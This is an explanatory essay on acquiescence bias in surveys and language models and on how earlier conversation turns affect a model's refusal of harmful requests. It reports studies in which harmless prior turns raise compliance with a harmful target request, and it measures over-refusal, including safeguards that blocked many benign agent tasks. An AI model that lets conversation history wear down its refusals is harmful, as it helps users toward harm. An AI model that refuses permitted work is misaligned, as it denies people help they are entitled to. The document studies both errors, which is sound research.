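# Acquiescence bias, question order effects and refusal in language models

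## Surveys, refusals and the effect of earlier requests

Acquiescence and question order effects are two well-documented sources of error in surveys. Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is a tendency to agree with statements or answer yes to questions regardless of their content. A question order effect occurs when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. Survey researchers have studied both in people for decades and devised remedies for them. In large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, refusal means declining to supply what a user asked for, usually because the request looks harmful.

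A model may have answered several harmless requests before it receives a harmful one, much as a person who reaches the ninth question of a survey has already answered eight. This raises the question of whether the harmless requests make the model more likely to comply with the harmful one, and whether someone who knew the survey literature would have predicted that effect. If the survey findings apply to models, the survey remedies might too. Researchers could then mix questions worded in opposite directions so that the tendency to agree cancels out, or vary the order of their requests, both when they test models for refusal and when they train models to refuse.

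### Survey items and split ballots

A survey item is a question or statement and the answers offered with it. An open-ended item lets people reply in their own words, a closed-ended item gives them a list of answers, and an agree-disagree item gives them a statement to accept or reject. The format can greatly affect the answers. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, after the 2008 US presidential election, 58% of respondents chose the economy as the issue that had mattered most to their vote when they were given a list of five issues, but only 35% named it when they had no list.

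A survey percentage depends on the question as well as on the public's views. Researchers measure the question's effect with a split-ballot experiment, in which they write two versions of the questionnaire, give each to a random half of the sample, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the halves alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the version. In January 2019, half of one sample was asked about the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half was asked the same question about "good jobs". Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* reports that 60% said there were plenty of jobs and 48% said there were plenty of good jobs, so adding one word lowered the result by 12 percentage points. According to Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, experiments that compare ways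 of asking the same question go back about a hundred years.

Sampling noise can be large. Fowler (2004) compared question wordings with about 75 adults per version in one study and about 340 in another. If opinion is evenly divided and two groups of 75 are given identical wording, chance alone will produce a difference of up to 16 points in 19 comparisons out of 20. With groups of 340, the margin is about 7.5 points.

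The same design can test for order effects. Both halves of the sample get identically worded questions, but in different orders. Pew Research Center says that when the order affects the answers, researchers typically report only the answers of people who got the item first, since no earlier question in the set could have influenced them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a direct request, meaning one with nothing before it.

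### What a chat model reads before it replies

A chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. Anthropic's guide *Context windows* explains that the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the user's new message, and that the model's reply then becomes part of the next input. The interface through which other programs call Claude, Anthropic's model, normally keeps no memory between calls, so the calling program sends the full history every time, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

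People cannot unhear a question, so surveys test order effects by randomly splitting respondents into halves. A model starts each fresh conversation with no history, so a researcher can put the same request to the same model with and without earlier turns, and repeat both as often as the budget allows. The interface also accepts assistant turns that the model never wrote. Some experiments use this to script the whole history, including the model's supposed earlier answers, while others use the model's own answers. Results from a scripted history may not hold for a real one.

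### Refusing and its two errors

Developers teach refusal after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, an objective that doesn't distinguish between helpful and harmful requests. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant helps with most requests and declines a few. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades can encourage refusal or discourage it. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the grade for a reply to a harmless prompt is the average of two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from a second language model that detects and discourages refusals.

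A model that learns from examples when to refuse may comply with a harmful request or refuse a safe one, an error that researchers call over-refusal. Anthropic reported rates for both errors in its September 2026 system card, a published test report, for the model Claude Fable 5.1. With no standing instructions, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful prompts and refused none of the benign ones. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the harmless share rose to 99.53%, while over-refusal rose by much less, from zero to 0.34%. A test that covered only harmful prompts would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

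It is safer to define compliance and refusal by the substance of a reply than by its wording. Compliance means supplying the substance of what the user asked for, and refusal means declining to supply it. The judge in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". Fable 5.1 sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail, which a judge that checks for phrases might count as a refusal. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies, even though many of them actively discouraged the user.

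*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to cybersecurity requests into refusal, compliance and bounded assistance, which is useful help that holds back the operational part. It separately counts cases in which the provider's filter blocks the request and the model writes nothing. Such blocks can be common. In Anthropic's tests, run without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the earlier Claude Fable 5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.01%. Yet in June 2026 DeepLearning.AI reported, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, that outside evaluators had seen the product refuse about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. The tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the safeguards, which flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", plausibly explain much of the gap.

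### Three things called yes

"Saying yes" can mean agreeing with a statement, as when a survey respondent ticks "agree", outputting the word "yes", or doing what someone asked, as when a model writes a letter for a user. Acquiescence research is about agreement, which it often measures by the word "yes", while refusal research is about whether models do what they are asked.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked models questions about the same legal texts in opposite forms. A model that thinks a clause is valid should answer yes to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Comparing the answers makes it possible to distinguish a bias towards an opinion from a bias towards a word. In English, Braun found mostly a bias towards the word "no", whichever opinion it expressed.

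Compliance has even less to do with saying "yes", because most requests are not yes-or-no questions and a reply can fulfil them without containing either word. Compliance also differs from agreement. A model can write the best case for a policy without endorsing it, or accept that a user has a good reason for asking and still decline. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* instructs its refusal judge to return "yes" when a reply is a refusal. A judge that tends to say "yes" would therefore overstate how often the model refuses, and one with the leaning towards "no" that Braun reports would understate it, even if the model under test had not changed.

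Evidence that a model agrees too readily is not by itself evidence that it complies too readily. Experiments on requests would also have to show that the same habit produces both.

### The history effect

Take one target request, the final request whose outcome the experiment measures, and keep it the same word for word. Ask it directly. Then ask it after a history, meaning the turns that precede it in the same conversation, made up of requests that a careful assistant would answer without hesitation. The history effect is the difference in compliance:

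history effect = compliance rate after the history − compliance rate when asked directly

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measures this quantity alongside the effect of earlier refused requests. Every trial is a fresh conversation under one fixed set of standing instructions, and every trial ends with the target request. In one condition a harmless factual question on the same topic comes first. With n target requests, Jordan takes the difference for each request and averages:

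Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ after history − pᵢ direct)

Here pᵢ is the share of trials on request i in which the model complied. Two judge models from other companies see only the final request and the reply, so the earlier turns cannot bias their ratings. A trial counts as compliance only if both judges rate it as compliance.

Suppose a researcher sends a model the same harmful request 100 times on its own and 100 times after the model has answered a harmless question.

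| Condition | Complied | Partial help | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| After a harmless question | 22 | 18 | 60 |

The compliance rate rises from 12% to 22%, a history effect of +10 percentage points. Percentage points are the better measure here because the relative increase, 83%, makes the effect sound much larger. The refusal rate is unchanged because the added compliance came from responses that would otherwise have given partial help. A study that reported only refusals would therefore find no history effect.

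A ten-point difference from 100 trials per condition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 20 points. More trials would narrow the interval for this request but provide little evidence about others, since the same history may raise compliance with one request and lower it with another. Jordan found that most of the variation in the effect between requests was real rather than noise, so precision depended on the number of requests and hardly on the number of trials per request.

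The same subtraction applies to safe requests. A positive history effect is a safety problem for harmful requests but an improvement for safe requests that the model tends to refuse. A history that produced both effects would have made the model more willing in general without making it any worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

### Isolated prompts and long sessions

Most refusal benchmarks measure only the direct rate. Jordan notes that the standard collections of harmful requests and the standard over-refusal suites all label single prompts with no conversation before them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is typical. It uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, two sets of safe requests that sound sensitive. It generates one reply to each prompt and reports the share of replies that a classifier labels as direct or indirect refusals.

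People do not use the models one isolated prompt at a time. Current Claude models can hold up to a million tokens of conversation. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, Claude summarises earlier messages as a chat approaches its limit so that the conversation can continue. After that, the early requests reach the model partly as a summary. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, build up history faster. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that agents in production often run out of context space. In the experiments of Jordan and of Yang and colleagues, earlier turns raised compliance in some conditions and lowered it in others, so a score from isolated prompts may not hold throughout a long session.

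Few multi-turn tests isolate the effect of earlier requests. In Anthropic's child safety tests, Fable 5.1 without standing instructions gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single harmful prompts and behaved appropriately in 84% of multi-turn conversations. The 16-point gap does not measure the effect of conversation history alone, because the conversations contain different requests from the single prompts, a simulated user follows a written plan and set of tactics, and one bad reply fails the whole conversation.

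*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares single exchanges with longer runs on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Across eight models, the two refusal rates differ by 6.3 points on average. Four models refused more in the longer runs and four refused less. However, prompt format and tools changed along with length, and the paper describes the comparison as indicative, not controlled.

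MS-XSB, the multi-turn over-refusal benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), is closer to an ordinary session. It has 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, and at every turn the model receives the current prompt and up to four of its own preceding responses. The prompts in each scenario always come in the same order, so if refusals become rarer as a session goes on, the later prompts may just be easier to answer.

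## Acquiescence in people and in language models

Acquiescence affects exams as well as surveys. In 1942 the psychologist Lee Cronbach found that some students answer "true" more readily than others on true-false exams. A student who marks "true" whenever in doubt gets the unfamiliar true statements right and the unfamiliar false ones wrong, so the true statements do little to separate strong students from weak ones. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, this makes scores based on the true statements less reliable and valid, and scores based on the false statements more so.

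In 1946 Cronbach called such habits "response sets", which he defined as habits or temporary dispositions that make people answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. Besides agreeing, they include guessing when unsure, favouring the ends of a rating scale and choosing "uncertain" to avoid commitment. This definition covers both habits that last an hour and habits that last for years, and in 1958 Jackson and Messick proposed the separate term "response style" for a stable habit of answering in one direction regardless of content. "Response set" then refers only to a temporary habit produced by the test or by the run of earlier items. For example, someone who agrees with most statements in any questionnaire has an acquiescent style, while someone who ticks "agree" without reading after ticking it fifteen times is showing a response set.

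In 1960, Couch and Keniston treated the tendency to agree as a personality variable. They called people who tend to agree "yeasayers" and people who tend to disagree "naysayers", and found that people who acquiesced on personality questionnaires tended to be extroverted, expressive and impulsive. In a review of response styles, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas list naysaying as a separate style called disacquiescence.

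Leonard Rorer argued in 1965 that response styles were largely a myth. Part of the case was that different measures of acquiescence barely correlate, although they should if they all measure the same trait. Defenders replied that better measures do detect it. When researchers add up raw agreement on a scale with equal numbers of opposite items, people's tendency to agree is consistent across items, even when the wording is clear. Both sides could be right, since a tendency can be consistent within one questionnaire and not carry over to another.

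### How much people acquiesce, and why

Krosnick put the acquiescence effect at around 10% in 1999, according to Braun. Hill and Roberts measured it in 2023 with a split ballot on political rumours, in which some respondents saw a claim such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw its negation. Without acquiescence, the share who endorse the claim should equal the share who reject the negation. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reports a gap of 14.7 percentage points in one of Hill and Roberts's surveys.

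Researchers have offered several explanations for acquiescence. People may agree out of politeness, because contradicting someone is awkward. They may defer to a researcher who seems to know more than they do. Or they may agree to get through the questionnaire with less effort. Politeness should matter most when an interviewer is present, deference should fade as respondents know more about the topic, and low effort should concentrate the bias among people who aren't paying attention. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, notes that researchers first conceived of acquiescence as agreeing with items one is at a loss to answer. All of these explanations fit the observation that people acquiesce more when they are unsure, so finding more acquiescence on obscure questions doesn't settle which one is right.

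The Hill and Roberts surveys give some evidence about the role of effort. The original analysis found the most acquiescence among the least educated respondents. However, the survey vendor had coded missing education as −3105 for 14 people, an error Hill and Roberts (2025) acknowledged in a correction. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce most. Cruz and colleagues suspected that careless or dishonest respondents were behind this pattern. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original online platform and 3,036 on a panel known for better answers. The gap was 11.7 points on the original platform and 4.9 on the panel, where the link with education disappeared.

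Attention also mattered within each panel. For a respondent coded 4 on the education scale, Cruz and colleagues' regressions imply a gap of about 17 points on the original platform among people who failed every attention check and 9 among those who passed them all. On the better panel, the gaps are 9 and 5 points. Low effort seems to explain a large part of the bias, but not the 5 points that remain among attentive people on the better panel. Deference found little support as an explanation, because acquiescence did not correlate with scores on a short test of political knowledge. Politeness towards an interviewer can't be the cause in an online survey, though people may still feel awkward about contradicting whoever wrote the question.

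Response times complicate the low-effort explanation. If people agreed only to save effort, agreement should be fast and habitual agreers should finish early. Across three studies, Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, found that "agree" responses were slower than others. People with a stronger acquiescent style were no faster overall, although they were relatively quick when they agreed. The habit seems to make agreeing easier, but not to speed people through the whole questionnaire.

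### Separating the trait from the bias

A person who agrees with "I worry about things" may be anxious or may agree with everything. Adding "I keep my cool" helps distinguish the two, because an anxious person should reject it and someone who agrees with everything should accept it. The first statement is forward-keyed (agreement shows more of the trait, here neuroticism) and the second is reverse-keyed (agreement shows less of it).

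Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this idea into a measurement model:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

or, in symbols,

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the answer of respondent i to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, and kⱼ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is θᵢ and the bias is bᵢ, which is positive for a yea-sayer and negative for a naysayer. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise εᵢⱼ and leaves two equations, in which F is the mean answer to the forward items and R the mean answer to the reverse items:

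F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait has opposite signs in the two equations and the bias has the same sign in both. Subtracting one from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

On a 1–5 scale with a midpoint of 3, a respondent might average 4.2 on forward items and 3.4 on reverse items. The trait score is the midpoint plus half the difference between these means, or 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. The bias is the average of the two means minus the midpoint, or 3.8 − 3 = +0.8. This person is slightly above the middle on the trait and agrees much too readily.

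A researcher who used only forward items would have scored the same person at 4.2. Using only reverse items, scored backwards, would have given 6 − 3.4 = 2.6. In general, if a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The bias disappears at p = ½, which is why psychologists use equal numbers of forward and reverse items, called balanced keying.

The formulas are valid only if the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item and respondents understand the reversals. A very anxious person who overlooks every reversal might answer 5 throughout. The formulas would then return an average trait of 3 and a bias of +2, even though the person misread half the items and has no tendency to agree. The same problem arises with language models, which often handle negation badly.

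For a whole group of respondents, the correlation between F and R, written ρ, shows whether they differ mainly in trait or in bias. If they differ in trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and ρ is negative. If they differ in bias, both means rise and fall together and ρ is positive. On the assumption that trait and bias are independent, the bias accounts for this share of the variance between respondents:

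bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied the model to a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had already answered. They gave the questionnaire to 56 chat models, 46 with downloadable weights and 10 proprietary, and treated each chat model as one respondent. They presented each item in a new conversation, with the same wording people had seen. The questionnaire measures five traits, and between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

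| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse means | −0.69 to −0.82 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of variance due to bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |

Models that agree more that they worry also tend to agree more that they keep their cool, whereas people who agree more with one statement agree less with the other. Five of the 56 models gave every item the same number, which makes their F and R identical, so their responses are attributed entirely to bias. Without those five, the correlations still range from +0.55 to +0.74.

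The 81–90% figure is the share of the variance between models that is due to bias. It does not mean that bias determines nine-tenths of any one answer. If every model had the same large bias, the share would be zero, because bias would not vary between them. The share can also be high because the models differ little in the trait itself, and Meyer and colleagues found that they cluster near the middle of the trait scale.

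On an index that averages absolute bias across several questionnaires and tasks, the average person scores 0.09, the proprietary models 0.23 and the open models 0.48. The human score is based on averaged answers, in which individual quirks cancel out, and this makes people look less biased than they are. Compared with individual people, the proprietary models match the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but show roughly double the human bias on openness and extraversion. The open models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

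Such a bias can make a questionnaire seem reliable when it isn't. Psychologists often judge a scale by how well its items correlate with one another, which they summarise with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. If all the items are forward-keyed, people who tend to agree score high on every item and people who tend to disagree score low, so the items correlate even if they measure nothing else. Meyer and colleagues checked 29 instruments, including measures of risk-taking. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models produced alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to around zero. Across instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 in the models, compared with −0.41 in people.

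Misread negation doesn't seem to be the explanation. When Meyer and colleagues dropped the reverse items that contain a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse items changed by at most 0.08.

It is less clear that the bias is acquiescence. On a rating scale, b is a pull towards one end, which could be a pull towards "strongly agree", the number 5 or the last option in a list. When a model chooses between two gambles, b is a pull towards the option labelled A or B, which has nothing to do with agreeing. Reversing the response scale on half the items of a questionnaire might separate these possibilities, but Meyer and colleagues note that nobody has tried it.

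The bias is also above zero in some models and below zero in others. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they seem to want to hear, which developers may encourage by training on human approval. A sycophantic model should say yes too often, and a model biased towards answers that look good should score as agreeable and calm, which would appear as trait. The argument is good against a single push towards yes in all models, but weaker against the possibility that different training recipes pushed models in different directions. Meyer and colleagues also tested no models that had yet to be trained on human approval.

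*Response Sets* uses the word "style" only for habits with some generality across tests and outside them. The models' bias is stable in direction and size within a questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. By that standard it is narrower than a response style, much as Rorer suspected was true of people.

### Which way models lean

Earlier results differed on the direction of the bias. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item personality test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared them with about a million people who had taken it online. They scored the reverse items backwards and subtracted the mean of those scores from the mean of the forward items. On a 1–5 scale that difference is F − (6 − R), which equals 2b. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher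 than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, so all three models leaned towards agreement. The imaginary respondent with a bias of +0.8 would have scored 1.6.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, found no consistent acquiescence bias in language models. They rewrote two-option survey questions as suggestive yes-or-no questions that began with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree". Across 176 question pairs, some of the nine models shifted towards the suggested answer, as people would be expected to, and others did not. Models trained on human feedback were less sensitive to the rewording than models without that training, but more sensitive to typing errors, which people tend to ignore.

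Braun thought that "wouldn't you agree" might have muddied the result, because the meaning of "yes" after a negative question is unclear. Braun's own experiment put about 38,000 question variants to five models in English, German and Polish. Each question about a text appeared in five wordings:

- a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void"
- a plain yes-or-no question
- "Do you agree that …?"
- "Don't you agree that …?"
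- "Do you disagree that …?"

Braun used the neutral choice as the baseline. In English, all five models gave the answer equivalent to "no" more often when the question was in yes-or-no form, which is the evidence for a bias towards "no". GPT-4o, for instance, chose the first neutral option for 63% of the English questions but answered "yes" to only 37% of the plain yes-or-no versions. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

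However, the neutral choice may have its own bias. The option equivalent to "yes" always came first, so a model that favours the first option would also seem to shift towards "no" when the options were removed. The "disagree" wording is also a problem, because "no" there means that the model accepts the statement, which corresponds to the first neutral option. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second option, and found that "no" became more common in four of the five models. Compared with the first option, "no" became less common in all five.

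The keyed-item model needs no neutral baseline. "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" form a forward and a reverse item, so a consistent respondent's two yes rates should add up to 100%. Any excess is a surplus of yes answers, equal to 2b in percentage points. Braun's published counts give these surpluses:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +26 | −4 | +27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +20 | −15 | +17 |
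| Gemma-2-27B | +28 | +16 | +7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +30 | +34 | +62 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | 0 | +32 |

When answers are compared with those to the opposite wording, four of the five models say yes too often in English and GPT-4o is almost neutral. In Polish, all five lean towards yes. Comparing the same answers with those to a two-option question instead suggests a pull towards "no". The opposite wording is the better comparison for acquiescence because it doesn't depend on how models choose between listed options.

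Some of the surplus may come from misreading the questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions, which could happen if it largely didn't distinguish between the two words. That can't be true of Llama-3.3-70B, which answered yes to 38% of the "agree" questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions.

Braun's counts also contain a pattern that looks more like human acquiescence. In English, all five models moved towards the answer that the wording suggested, whatever their general leaning. Adding "Do you agree" to the plain question raised the share of yes answers by 1 to 8 points. Adding "Don't you agree", which hints more strongly at the expected answer, raised it by 5 to 16 points.

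*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including more recent ones, on questions with a correct answer. A typical item states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it follows that the person might be there. The paper measured bias as the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is no. If a model answers every question either yes or no, this difference also equals 2b, so the results are on the same scale as Braun's and the human survey gaps.

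| Respondents | Questions | Surplus of yes answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People, better panel (Cruz and colleagues) | Political claims | +5 |
| People, original platform in 2025 (Cruz and colleagues) | Political claims | +12 |
| Five models (Braun) | Legal texts, in English | −2 to +30 |
| 29 models (Hasan and colleagues) | Logical inferences | −66 to +84 |

The human figures are averages over thousands of people, some of whom acquiesce far more than others, whereas each model's figure describes that model alone. Even so, many models have a bias several times the human average, in either direction. Size does not predict the direction. In the Qwen 3 family, the surplus is +84 for the smallest model, −57 at 4 billion parameters, +28 at 8 billion and −39 at 14 billion. Among the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +10, Claude Opus 4.7 −25 and GPT-5.4-mini −34. Hasan and colleagues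 switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so these are immediate answers, and models that reason first may be less biased.

Wording can change whether the same model leans towards yes or no. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". They counted the same answer as correct in both. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 84.5% of those with "not". The figures for Opus 4.7 were 10% and 66%. Like "Don't you agree", "Is it not correct that" can sound like an invitation to confirm what follows. The models may have been agreeing with the speaker, or they may have read the question as most English speakers would, with "yes" meaning that the statement is correct, a reading that the study's scoring counts as an error.

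Models often have a large bias towards one answer, larger than the average person's. These results can be reconciled because the direction of that bias depends on the model, the type of question and the form of the answer. Three models on one personality test happened to lean towards agreement, but tests of a wider range of models and tasks also found some that lean towards disagreement. The results therefore don't support a general rule that language models tend to agree.

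### Copying the training text

If "yes" is a more common reply than "no" in ordinary text, pretraining might make it a language model's default answer. Some researchers have proposed a similar explanation for people, especially young children, who are known to say yes too often. On this view, children repeat the answer they hear most, and social pressure has little effect.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used models to test the idea, reasoning that a model learns from text and has no social life. The 16 models came from four families. Half were base models, which had only been pretrained, and half were versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions. The questions came from two sets, each with equal numbers of yes and no answers. One set asks about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The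 other gives a sentence of context and asks about it. Bhatt and Ivanova compared the probabilities each model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

All four families leaned towards yes on the general knowledge questions, but three of the four leaned towards no on the questions with context. If frequency were the cause, models trained on broadly similar text should lean the same way on both sets. Adding an instruction and two worked examples to the prompt also reversed the direction for some families.

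Bhatt and Ivanova then tried to remove the bias in two ways. First, they measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no" when the model was given no question, which should reflect the general frequency of the words, and subtracted that difference from every answer. If frequency explained the bias, this should have reduced it to about zero. In three of the four combinations of question set and prompt, it overcorrected, and in one of those it left a bias of about the original size in the opposite direction. In the fourth, it removed only 56% of the bias. The second method estimated the average bias on a sample of questions from the same set and subtracted that. It removed between 91% and 106% of the bias, where 100% would be exact. The bias is therefore easy to correct, but only with an estimate from the same kind of question.

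This is good evidence against the simple version of the frequency explanation. It does not rule out a more elaborate version, in which a model copies how often "yes" follows each type of question. Legal questions and questions about animals, for example, might well have different typical answers in the training text. Testing this version would require counts of those answers by question type, which Bhatt and Ivanova did not have.

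Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that yes-bias in people probably has a social origin, since models that learn from human language do not reproduce it. This conclusion is less well supported than their finding about models, because people may pick up habits from the speech around them in ways that models don't.

Their comparison of base and instruction-trained models bears on the question Meyer and colleagues left open. Within each family, both kinds of model were biased in the same direction when given the same questions and prompt. Instruction training reduced the bias by 0.04 to 0.17 on average, on a scale where always saying yes scores 1. In these models, at least, the bias existed before developers trained them to be helpful, so it is harder to explain as a by-product of learning to please users.

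### From answers to requests

None of these studies measured b and compliance in the same models and correlated them, so they don't show whether yea-saying models are also compliant.

These studies contain two hints that a model can lean towards answering yes and still not do what the user asks. DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, almost never answered "no" when that was correct. Yet it gave neither yes nor no to 61.5% of the questions, which Hasan and colleagues describe as refusing to answer. Changing the activity in the question, for example from a party to a celebration, moved this refusal rate between 46% and 72%, although nothing in the questions was harmful. Tjuatja and colleagues wanted to include GPT-4 in their study but could rarely get a valid answer from it, which they attributed to OpenAI's safety restrictions. Sühr and colleagues did get answers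 from GPT-4, and those leaned towards agreement. Both hints are weak evidence, since one comes from a single small model and the other from a failed attempt to test GPT-4.

The bias does matter when someone asks a model about its own behaviour. A safety questionnaire might ask whether the model would help with various harmful tasks, with "yes" always the worrying answer. A tendency to say yes or no would then make the model look dangerous or safe, regardless of how it responded to actual requests. Meyer and colleagues found more bias on measures of risk-taking (average score 0.51) than on measures of personality (0.30), so safety questionnaires may be especially vulnerable.

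A stable response style can make a model comply too often, but it can't by itself make the model comply more often later in a conversation. Suppose a model has some willingness w to fulfil a particular request and a stable style b that makes it more willing in general. Its tendency to comply is w + b both when the user asks directly and after a harmless history, so the history effect, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If the earlier turns also produce a response set, a temporary shift s in the tendency to comply, the history effect is s.

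Research on acquiescence in models has concentrated on response style. Braun made every question independent of the others, and in their main results Meyer and colleagues started a new conversation for each item. They also ran versions in which the model could see the earlier items, and apparent consistency still depended heavily on the proportion of reverse-keyed items. This shows that the bias persists in a longer conversation, but not whether it grows. Sühr and colleagues came closer to testing response sets by fixing a model's first answer and letting it complete the other 59 items of a personality test in the same conversation. GPT-4's answers then separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items less clearly than when it played assigned characters. Because the characters were also missing, the earlier answers may not have been the cause.

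A direct test would mix forward and reverse items in random order in one long conversation and calculate b separately for the early and late items. If b rose after a run of questions whose correct answer was yes, the model would have acquired a response set for agreeing. A further experiment would have to establish whether that response set extends to requests. For requests, the closest counterpart of b is the criterion, the level of apparent harm at which a model refuses, because a change in the criterion also shifts decisions in one direction whatever the request.

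## Readiness to refuse and ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones

Signal detection theory can separate a model's general readiness to refuse from its ability to recognise harm. Psychologists developed the theory for perceptual decisions under uncertainty. A listener who must report faint tones can catch more of them by saying yes more often, but will then also report tones when there are none. Counting both correct and false reports distinguishes how well the listener hears from how readily they say yes.

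For refusals, a harmful request corresponds to the tone. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

Signal detection theory assumes that each request has some degree of apparent harm and that the model refuses when this exceeds a threshold. Safe requests form one bell curve along the scale of apparent harm, and harmful requests form another, centred higher. In the simplest version, the two curves are equally wide. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A model with a higher c refuses less often because its threshold for apparent harm is higher.

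Both quantities can be calculated from H and FA with a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) = 0. Ninety per cent of it lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so z(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.1) = −1.28. If the centres lie d'/2 on either side of the midpoint and the threshold is at c, then

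z(H) = d'/2 − c

z(FA) = −d'/2 − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c, and adding them removes d':

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The keyed-item model uses the same subtraction and addition to separate trait from bias. d' corresponds to the trait and c to the bias.

### Two histories with the same effect on harmful requests

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of safe ones when users ask directly. Then d' = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and c = 0. Two different histories could each reduce its refusals of harmful requests to 84%:

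| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After a history that raises only the criterion | 84% | 6% | 2.56 | 0.30 |
| After a history that raises only harmful compliance | 84% | 10% | 2.26 | 0.15 |

Only the second history lowers d', but both histories have an effect of +6 percentage points on harmful requests, so a study that tests only harmful requests can't distinguish between them.

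In the second case c also rises, even though the threshold hasn't moved along the scale of apparent harm. The harmful requests now look less harmful, which lowers the midpoint from which c is measured. A rise in c therefore doesn't show that the model can still tell harmful requests from safe ones as well as before, and studies need to report both numbers.

The scale also changes how history effects compare between models. If c rises by 0.3 and d' stays the same, a model that refused 60% of harmful requests will refuse 48%, and one that refused 99.9% will refuse 99.7%. The change in readiness is the same for both models, although the first model's refusal rate falls much more in percentage points.

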